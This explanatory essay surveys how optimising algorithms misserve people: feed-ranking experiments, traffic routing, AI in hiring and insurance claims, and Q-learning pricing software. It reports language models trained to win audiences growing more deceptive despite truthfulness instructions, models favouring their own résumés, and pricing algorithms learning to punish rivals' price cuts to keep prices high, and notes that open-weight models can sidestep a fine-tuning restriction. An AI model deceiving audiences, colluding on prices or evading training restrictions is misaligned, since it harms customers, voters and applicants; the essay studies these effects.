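*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) brings these effects into one framework. Functional misalignment is a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour an algorithm optimises for and the human goals its predictions should serve. It is "functional" in that the system performs as its designers intended.

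Lerman describes three mechanisms. The first is a bias in the data towards quick, emotional reactions, which are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. The second is the feedback loop between users and the ranker, which can enlarge small early differences. The third operates across millions of users and produces collective effects such as polarisation and mistaken ideas of what other people believe.

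The MusicLab experiment isolated the feedback loop between ranking and popularity. Participants listened to songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked them by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but the successful songs varied widely between identical copies of the site. The researchers measured the songs' quality in a control group and found it a poor guide to success. A popularity ranking and some early luck produced these results without personalisation or anger at political opponents.

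If Lerman is right, two common remedies, collecting more data about what people click on and making predictions more accurate, will fail because clicks are the wrong thing to measure. More accurate prediction likewise did not help the hospital score that predicted cost. Lerman thinks transparency is worth having but insufficient, because a person who understands how a feed provokes them can still react to it. Lerman proposes limiting the feedback loops instead.

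The framework is an argument based on other people's findings, and some parts are better supported than others. The Twitter audit and the MusicLab experiment provide good evidence for the first two mechanisms. The collective effects are harder to establish. Lerman applies the framework to politics and teenagers' mental health, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the harm to teenagers.

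### What the feed experiments found

Field experiments have mostly tested a narrower question, whether a person's feed changes that person's attitudes. Researchers often measure affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the opposing party, often combined with warmth towards one's own. They use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 degrees (warm).

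During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on two of the largest experiments. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that users who were given a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues note that the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

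In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) left Facebook's ranking on but moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in users' feeds. These posts made up 36.2% of what the treated users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitude.

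Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, so the chronological-feed study compared the chronological feed with one that had unusually little misinformation. This critique mainly concerns the study's findings on misinformation and does not show that its result for attitudes was wrong.

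Later researchers used browser extensions to rearrange feeds without the platforms' cooperation. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments with hostile political posts on X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party and support for partisan violence, and flagged posts with at least four. One experiment moved flagged posts down the feed, and the other inserted more of them.

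Participants who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The uncertainty is considerable, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the warmer group. The changes in exposure also affected anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. The researchers detected no effect on reposts, likes or time spent. Political posts in general got more engagement, but flagged posts got no more than other political posts, which fits poorly with the idea that hostility itself drives engagement.

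*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these independent trials, compared five alternative rankings with the ordinary feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. Taking the five together, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The fuller index of polarisation fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

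| Experiment | Users | Change to the feed | Length of the change | Effect on hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | Ranking switched on or off | 7 weeks | None detected, though views on issues moved when it was switched on |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | Fewer or more hostile political posts | 7 days | About 2 degrees in either direction |
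| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap narrower by 1.5 degrees |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each attitude, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found. The degrees in the table also don't all measure the same quantity, since Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the opposing party, while Stray and colleagues measured the gap between the two parties.

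The treatments also differed. Hiding posts from like-minded sources removes family news along with politics, and on Facebook most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning. Removing hostile posts acts more directly on how people feel about opponents. The results also depend on which outcomes are measured. Gauthier and colleagues would have reported no political effect if they had asked only about party loyalty and affective polarisation, which tend to change slowly.

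The length of treatment explains less than one might expect. Stray and colleagues found a change after months that was roughly similar in size to the change after a week, even though a week's treatment could have produced only a brief reaction that soon fades.

All four experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals and left everyone else's the same. A Polish party has no reason to rewrite its posts because a few thousand users have installed a browser extension. The friends whose posts the participants read also still had the ordinary ranking. The experiments therefore leave out most of what Facebook's internal documents describe. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform changes its ranking for everyone, since less polarised users tend to share less polarising material and writers would have new incentives. This is plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

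### The case against the radicalisation story

A stronger claim is that recommendation systems lead ordinary people step by step to extremism. It has most often been made about YouTube, whose recommendations are said to draw viewers down a "rabbit hole". Later studies, which Milli and colleagues review, found that people often reach extreme channels through links on other sites and through their own subscriptions, which suggests that many of them were already looking for such material.

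Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the behavioural research and concluded that public debate exaggerates both how much false and inflammatory content people see and how far algorithms are responsible. Exposure is low on average and concentrated among a small fringe of people who are strongly motivated to seek it out. The Facebook data are consistent with this. In 2020, political content made up 6.9% of what the median American user saw, and only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

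The sceptics are right that the evidence for mass radicalisation by algorithm is weak, but their findings carry less weight against the milder effects described above. A subscription is poor evidence of independent demand if a ranker first showed the user the account, as happened on X. Low average exposure also does not rule out a change in how parties campaign, which would affect voters who never open the app. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* likewise finds no strong support for widespread effects from "filter bubbles" and concentrates on the incentives to produce and distribute divisive content.

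### Ranking by stated preference or cross-party approval

If clicks are a poor guide to what users want, a platform could ask users directly. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly twenty tweets that each user had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up a new timeline. This timeline contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's own selection.

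Most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. People's considered preferences apparently include some hostility, so a ranker that followed them closely might show users a more one-sided set of tweets. In a variant, the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without attacks on opponents. This greatly reduced the hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side. Both timelines drew on a very small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranker had chosen, so a platform with millions of posts might get different results.

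A ranking can instead aim for cross-party approval. In one of the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, a language model judged whether both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a political post valuable, interesting and engaging. Posts that passed replaced the ordinary political ones. The measured drop in polarisation was too small to distinguish from chance. Two other rankings produced statistically significant reductions. One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning while demoting insults and outrage, and it reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations. The other added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum and reduced it by 0.044.

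The five rankings had small and inconsistent effects on how long people used the platforms. Across all five, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. X's engagement ranking was evidently not getting as much engagement as it could, although the cross-party ranking did reduce time on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of the added news and a ranking that showed politicians and groups defying stereotypes of their party.

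The people who wrote the posts in these trials were writing for the platforms' existing rankers and had no reason to try for a high cross-party score. Facebook also intended its points for meaningful interaction as a healthier measure, and publishers learned how to earn them within the year.

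## Services that serve rival clients or draw on a shared resource

Facebook's points system gave each publisher a reason to provoke its readers as long as its rivals were doing so. The same pressure can arise without a platform that ranks everyone, when services work for clients with conflicting interests or draw on a resource the clients share, such as road space.

In game theory, a party's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. In an equilibrium, every party is already playing a best response, so none gains by changing alone, even if the outcome is bad for all of them.

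### Two firms decide whether to automate

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms whose workers are also their customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the wages it saves. The worker then has less to spend, and all the firms in the market share the lost sales.

Suppose two firms of equal size pay their workers $100 a day, and AI can do each job for $60. Replacing a worker saves $40 a day. The replaced worker makes up a quarter of the lost wage from other work or benefits, and would have spent 80% of the missing $75 on the two firms' products. Sales therefore fall by $60, or $30 for each firm. The table applies the paper's formula to these invented numbers to show each firm's change in daily profit per job when a firm automates all of its jobs or none.

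| | Firm B keeps its workers | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps its workers | A: $0, B: $0 | A: −$30, B: +$10 |
| Firm A automates | A: +$10, B: −$30 | A: −$20, B: −$20 |

Each firm is $10 better off if it automates, whatever the other does. Both therefore automate and lose $20 per job, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't solve it, because each firm would gain by breaking the promise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income wouldn't change the choice either, since it adds the same amount to sales whether or not a firm automates. A $30 tax on each automated job, equal to the damage done to the other firm, would make keeping the workers the better choice.

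The dilemma arises only when the saving is larger than the firm's own share of the lost sales ($30) but smaller than the whole loss ($60). If AI cost $30 a day instead of $60, the saving would be $70, and both firms would gain $10 per job by automating together, although their workers would still lose. With more firms in the market, each bears a smaller share of the loss and has more reason to automate. A monopolist doesn't face the dilemma because it bears the whole loss.

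In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative figures, AI costs 30% of the wage, which is outside the range of the strict dilemma. They get a milder result by assuming that each further job is harder to automate than the last. Firms with many competitors then automate at twice the rate that would maximise their joint profit. If displaced workers instead move into better-paid jobs, each firm gains from its rivals' layoffs, and all of them automate too little. The researchers consider this less likely because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of income. The model shows what the outcome depends on, but it does not measure whether any real industry has automated too much.

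### Braess's paradox

Thousands of drivers on a road network can end up in the same position as the two firms. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can make every driver's trip longer.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, through either town A or town B. Each route has a narrow road, which takes (number of drivers)/100 minutes, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and second on the route through B. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switched routes would have a slightly longer trip, so the even split is an equilibrium.

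The city then opens a link from A to B that takes no time at all. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes, so others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which still beats 45. Every driver therefore chooses both narrow roads, and every trip takes

4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes.

Going back to an old route would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody does. The free link has added 15 minutes to everyone's trip.

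Closing the link would bring back the 65-minute trip. A planner who could assign routes would do slightly better by leaving it open and sending only 500 drivers across. Those 500 would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would take 67.5, for an average of 64.7. But a navigation app that sought each user's fastest route would never recommend the 67.5-minute trip while a 45-minute one was available.

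The price of anarchy is the average travel time when everyone chooses their own route, divided by the lowest average that a planner could achieve. Here it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017) traces the idea to work by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou in 1999 and by Roughgarden and Tardos in 2002. If the delay on every road rises in a straight line with traffic, the ratio cannot exceed 4/3, however large the network. The ratio is exactly 4/3 in a 1920 example by the economist Arthur Pigou. One road always takes an hour, and another takes an hour if everyone uses it and proportionally less otherwise. When drivers choose for themselves, they all use the second road and take an hour, while an even split would average 45 minutes. Real roads can jam suddenly as they fill, and the ratio can then exceed 4/3.

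The same reasoning applies to other resources that slow down with use, including a computing queue that many AI agents share.

Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, estimated the ratio at between 1.11 and 1.22, using the daily journeys of thousands of students in Singapore by car, bus and metro. Total travel time was therefore 11% to 22% longer than it would have been under perfect coordination. Most students were already close to their own best route, so better advice to each of them could have saved little of that extra time.

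### What navigation apps have done to traffic

Drivers chose routes for themselves long before navigation apps, but with patchy knowledge of the roads. An app can help by showing them a clear road they did not know about, but if it shows everyone the same road, that road can become congested.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated morning peak traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They used real route recommendations from services including Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom, and raised the share of drivers who followed them from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The remaining drivers took roughly the fastest route, with some random error.

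As more drivers followed an app, traffic concentrated on fewer roads. At full adoption, the number of road segments in use fell by 12% to 14% in Florence, 4% to 7% in Milan and 10% to 14% in Rome. The effect on carbon dioxide emissions in heavy traffic varied by city. In Rome, Google Maps cut emissions most when 40% of drivers used it. At high adoption, emissions there were higher than with no app, by up to 2.2% for Google Maps and 9.1% for Bing Maps. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19% to 22% even when every driver used them. The researchers suggest that the apps sent Milan's drivers to main roads with spare capacity and Rome's to roads that were already busy.

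A TomTom setting that accounts for each driver's fuel use followed much the same pattern as the others, so a greener objective for each trip did not solve the problem. The simulation may overstate the crowding, though, because the services planned routes from typical traffic instead of live conditions and could not redirect drivers away from jams their own advice caused.

Apps can also harm people who don't use them. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* describes drivers leaving main roads for secondary roads not built for heavy traffic, which damaged the roads and endangered pedestrians. Many people there blamed the apps, and mayors wanted them to suggest only highways and main roads. In the Italian simulations, the apps moved traffic towards large roads overall. Both can be true, because a diversion too small to matter on a highway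 can overwhelm a village street.

The best real-world evidence on coordination comes from Google, which has an interest in the result. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, report a six-month experiment in ten large American cities. Google picked about 100 congested road segments in each city. Every other day, Google Maps steered drivers away from those segments when another route took a similar time, and on the remaining days it worked as usual. This changed the recommended route for under 2% of observed trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by about 0.35% across all the roads affected, including those that received the diverted traffic.

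The gain is small, but the method is strong because it changed the routing for a whole city at once and so captured the effects of drivers' routes on one another. The feed experiments changed what scattered individuals saw. Google avoided the hardest part of the problem by using only alternatives of similar length. An app that sent some users on clearly slower trips for the common good would risk losing them to a rival.

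### Application letters and screening software

In hiring, the shared resource is employers' trust in what applicants write. Writing a letter for a particular job used to take effort, but less for someone who understood the work, so employers could learn something from the letter. Economists call this a costly signal. Language models have removed most of the effort of writing such a letter.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short letter and a price. Before language models, tailoring the letter to the job one standard deviation better helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. After workers adopted the models, employers' willingness to pay for tailored letters fell sharply, and the letters stopped predicting whether the hired worker would complete the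 job successfully.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the consequences by modeling the earlier market and removing the letters from it. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The most able workers tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage when workers competed mainly on price. Wages fell by 5%, which left employers about as well off as before despite weaker hires.

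Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it gave some workers a letter-writing tool in April 2023. Access to the tool seemed to raise a worker's chance of a callback by 5.2%, though that estimate is fragile. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. So a worker who refused to use the tool would have given up any advantage it offered without restoring employers' trust in letters.

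Employers turned to the site's reputation score instead, and the score's correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. This may favour established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of hires or in wages up to September 2023, unlike the 5% fall in Galdin and Silbert's simulation. This may be partly because the simulation removed letters altogether, while workers used the site's tool for only 16.8% of them. The totals also don't show whether more able workers were losing jobs to less able ones.

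AI writing assistance can make a writer's expertise harder or easier to judge, depending on whom it helps most. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged the writers' expertise. ChatGPT raised the judges' errors by 4% to 9% on average, because it helped weaker candidates slightly more than stronger ones and made their pitches more alike. The judges also became 6% to 9% more interested in costlier evidence such as background checks. But among candidates from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped the experts more, and the judgements became more accurate.

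Better cover letters may not even help the applicants who send them. Economists at Tilburg University tested letters on recruiters from large Dutch companies and found that ChatGPT improved the letters but not the applicants' chances of a job, according to a university newsletter, SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026).

Employers have also automated their side of hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. When choosing between equally good résumés, most models favored their own version over the human one. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote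 their own résumés.

An applicant therefore has a reason to guess which model the employer uses and write with it. A correct guess is not evidence of the applicant's ability, and if many employers shared one screening model, the applicant would have the same advantage with each of them. Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or adding the votes of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. The tests used simulated employers and older models such as GPT-4o, so the size of the effect in current hiring is uncertain.

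### Insurance claims and appeals

American hospitals and doctors bill a patient's insurer, which can refuse to pay. Some treatments also need the insurer's approval in advance, called prior authorization. Céline Gounder's *The “AI vs AI” Era of Medical Claims* describes how this process is automated. The hospital's software turns a visit into notes and the notes into billing codes. The insurer's software then reviews the claim, which is approved, delayed or denied.

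Health insurers and care providers had both automated a good deal by the middle of the decade. In a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, cited in a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), 37% of large health insurers reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. The consultancy Oliver Wyman reports in *Payers, Providers Can Curb The AI Arms Race In Revenue Cycle* that many insurers have received more appeals, disputes and inquiries as hospitals and doctors have automated their paperwork.

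The volume of appeals rises because software makes more of them worth filing. In a hypothetical case, a clinic has a 40% chance of overturning the denial of a $100 claim, so an appeal is worth $40 on average. The clinic won't appeal if writing the appeal takes $60 of staff time, but it will if software can write it for $5, and so will every other clinic with a similar claim. The insurer then has more appeals to handle and a stronger reason to automate its answers.

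Whatever a hospital wins in such a dispute, the insurer loses, so the cost of the dispute is a net loss to the two of them together unless it makes the decisions more accurate. The American Hospital Association's *Should You Automate to Resolve Health Claim Denials?* (2025) cites an estimate by the company Premier that hospitals and other providers spent $25.7 billion on getting claims settled in 2023. That estimate comes from the hospitals' side, covers ordinary processing as well as disputes, and does not measure how much automation has added.

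Much of what each side says about the other is unproven. Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* (2025) reports that patients have sued UnitedHealth Group, Cigna and Humana, alleging that the companies used algorithms to deny care without human oversight. Becker's *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers* reports that insurers including Centene and Elevance Health have accused providers of "aggressive coding". The surveys show that insurers use AI, but not how often it changed a decision or whether the changed decisions were wrong.

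Patients have begun to use AI as well. Vollers (2025), in *AI vs. AI*, describes companies and non-profits that offer them AI tools for contesting denials and understanding medical bills. In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, Jennifer Oliva predicts that insurers will respond by using more AI themselves. She would prefer a system with fewer illegal denials, which would make many of the appeals unnecessary.

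### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

The services in these contests mostly did their jobs as designed. Competition can also change what a service learns to do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles.

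A third model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies. For each product, candidate or article, the model in training wrote two messages, and El and Zou trained it on the one the audience chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. El and Zou instructed the model to stay truthful throughout.

After training, the model competed against its untrained version on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for falsehoods. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

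| Task and type of falsehood | Model | Gain | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation of the product | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation of the product | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
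| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a material not in the product description. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from the "at least 78" in the article to 80. The share of campaign statements with populist language also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

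The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, where Qwen's rate went from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most of the other increases are much smaller, and Llama's disinformation on social media fell. Some headline comparisons also mix different models or training methods. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not. The gain in persuasion carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

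The seller gains only if the rival's model is untrained. If two sellers used the same trained model, they would be back to an even split, and customers would be reading more false claims than before. An engineer can see this fault by testing one model alone, unlike the fault in the booksellers' pricing loop, but a seller who corrected it might lose customers to one who did not.

A rule that binds all the rivals removes this penalty. OpenAI's training service rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media. A campaign could get around such a rule by using a model with downloadable weights, like the two in the experiment.

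### When competition helps the public

Rivals' losses are sometimes good for everyone else. Two shops setting prices face payoffs much like those in the automation table. Each gains by undercutting the other, but when both do, they earn less than if they had kept prices high. Customers pay less, though, and the public benefits as long as the shops' pricing software does not settle into tacit collusion.

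An appeal tool can help a patient whose insurer wrongly refused payment, even if the insurer and the hospital spend more on the dispute. Patients benefit if the extra appeals lead the insurer to correct more of its mistakes, but they face only further delay if it rejects those appeals as automatically as it rejected the claims.

Employers can also use AI to gather better evidence, not just to filter what applicants send. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews, although professional recruiters had not expected the AI to do better.

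## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

If two competing shops each expect the other to respond to a price cut with its own, both may keep their prices high without ever discussing it. This is called tacit collusion, and competition authorities have mostly tolerated it, partly because they thought it would be very hard for people to achieve. It may be easier for software that checks rivals' prices all day and responds within minutes.

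### Competitive and monopoly prices

Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them $1 each. Some customers prefer one shop's version, so a shop that charges a little more than its rival loses only some of its sales. The table shows daily profits at three pairs of prices, calculated from a demand model used in the main experiments on this subject.

| Shop A's price | Shop B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
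|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.92 | $1.66 | $20 | $41 |

The competitive price of $1.47 is the equilibrium for a single day. A single owner of both shops would charge $1.92, the monopoly price. At that price, each shop sells about 36 units a day instead of 47, and customers pay 45 cents more per unit.

If the shops think only about today's profit, the monopoly price won't last. Shop B can cut to $1.66 and earn $41. Shop A's best reply is then about $1.55, B's reply to that is about $1.51, and the cuts continue in smaller steps down to $1.47.

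The calculation changes if B expects its rival to respond. B's cut earns an extra $7 on the first day, but each later day at the competitive price of $1.47 earns it over $11 less than a day at $1.92 would. Even one such day would wipe out the gain, unless B puts little weight on future profit. Many economists use "collusion" only for high prices that rivals sustain in this way, by rewarding restraint and punishing cuts.

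### The Q-learning experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn such a strategy by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, a standard method of estimating by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation.

Each algorithm could charge any of 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Before choosing, it observed what both sellers had charged in the previous period, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It stored an estimated value for each price in each situation, or 3,375 values in total. It had no information about customers' demand and could not communicate with its rival. Its reward was its own profit.

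Write Q(s, a) for the estimated value of charging price a in situation s. After each period, the algorithm updated one entry in its table:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation].

The learning rate α sets the weight of the latest experience. The discount factor δ sets how much later profits count compared with present ones.

In an invented example, both sellers charged $1.92 yesterday, and one algorithm's table values a cut to $1.66 at 640. The algorithm tries the cut and earns $41. But the highest value in its table for the new situation is only 600, because in the past its rival has usually answered cuts with cuts. If α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, the updated value is

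0.85 × 640 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 600) ≈ 636.

The price cut earned an unusually high profit, but the algorithm's estimate of the cut's value fell. After this happens enough times, the algorithm will rate keeping the price unchanged above cutting it.

At first the algorithms chose prices at random, then gradually shifted towards the price with the highest estimated value. In the main experiment, each still chose at random about 14% of the time after 500,000 periods. A run ended when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

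The researchers measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per seller, π_N the profit at competitive prices and π_M the profit at monopoly prices. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect monopoly. The average over 1,000 runs was 0.85, equivalent to about $32 a day for each shop in the example above. When the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration, the gain stayed between about 0.70 and 0.90.

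They also made the algorithms short-sighted, so that the threat of later punishment had little effect. At a discount factor of 0.35, the gain fell to 0.16, of which rounding to the 15 available prices could account for 0.12. The algorithms therefore priced almost competitively when collusion was not worthwhile.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the algorithms were punishing price cuts, since high prices alone do not prove this. Once prices had settled, the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single period and then let both continue as usual. Where both had settled at 1.78, the other algorithm cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, however large the forced cut had been. The algorithm that had been forced to cut moved to a price just above that. Prices then climbed back, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods.

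The forced price cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and it typically reduced the discounted profits of the algorithm that made it by 3% to 4%. The algorithms also benefited from punishing price cuts only temporarily. Each kept trying random prices while it learned, so a permanent punishment would have kept both at low prices after the first experiment.

### Punishment or poor exploration?

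Other economists have offered a less strategic explanation. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes which suggest that the high prices come from the way Q-learning updates its table. The algorithm revises only the value of the price it has just charged. If it tries a low price while its rival is also charging very little, it earns a poor profit, lowers its estimate of that price's value and may rarely try it again, even after the rival's price has risen. Two such algorithms can end up with high prices because both have missed a profitable price cut.

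An earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak shows that this can happen. In it, Q-learning algorithms chose how much to produce, and they held back output, which raises prices. They held back even more when they had no memory of past actions and so could not punish each other. The 2025 survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* also cites work in which Q-learning algorithms that explored enough did not collude.

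In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the collusion is genuine when algorithms explore at random, as theirs did, whereas Asker's explored mechanically. Their original results support this. In about half of the main runs, each algorithm's prices were a best response to the other's strategy, and across all runs an algorithm could have gained only 0.2% on average by switching to its best response. Together with the results of the forced price cuts, this is good evidence of punishment in the algorithms they tested. It is weaker evidence about commercial software, because a modest change in how an algorithm explores can change the result.

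Customers pay the same whichever explanation is right, but the cause affects how long the high prices will last. If an algorithm has overlooked a profitable price cut, a rival with better software can take its customers. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a test in which a faster-learning algorithm exploited an ordinary Q-learner instead of colluding with it.

Prices can also rise without punishment or mistakes. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) model sellers whose software reacts to rivals by a simple rule, and who differ in how often they can change their prices. They find that such rules can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. For example, if one shop's software undercuts every rival within minutes, a shop that reprices once a week gains little from cutting its price. The slower shop may do better by charging more, which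 lets the faster one charge more too.

In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the profit gain also fell as the number of sellers rose, from 0.85 with two to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Early laboratory studies with people often found tacit collusion between two sellers but almost never among four, although some later studies found more collusion. The algorithms performed worst when a seller entered and left the market at random. The gain then fell below 0.60, and a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable.

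### The time needed to learn

At a typical setting, the algorithms needed 850,000 periods to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares such timescales with the German petrol market, where prices change about once an hour, so a million periods would take 114 years.

Calvano and colleagues give two partial answers to the objection that the algorithms learn too slowly. Their algorithms earned more than the competitive profit long before they settled, and a firm could train its software in a simulation before using it. To test the second idea, the researchers paired trained algorithms with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of the coordination had been specific to the old pair. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its old level. A tenth of 850,000 hours is still almost ten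 years, so training in simulation helps mainly in markets where prices change every few minutes or faster.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that a more advanced class of algorithms learned collusive prices much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs. Training algorithms before deployment is a less reliable way to shorten the learning time. The 2025 survey describes experiments in which collusion broke down when researchers moved trained algorithms from the training environment to the market. The survey also finds little evidence that Q-learning is common in commercial pricing, so it is unclear how far any of these learning times apply to real firms.

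### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany. Their prices are public, so researchers have a detailed record and pricing software can monitor rivals constantly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened after such software became widely available there in 2017.

The researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from changes in pricing. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary that shares the paper's title. For each station the team looked for the week in which each of four habits changed most sharply:

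- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to rivals' changes
- how it responded to movements in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather.

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

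A station with a better manager might both buy the software and earn more, so comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether the brand's headquarters was encouraging it. Headquarters' decision should not depend on the quality of any one station's manager.

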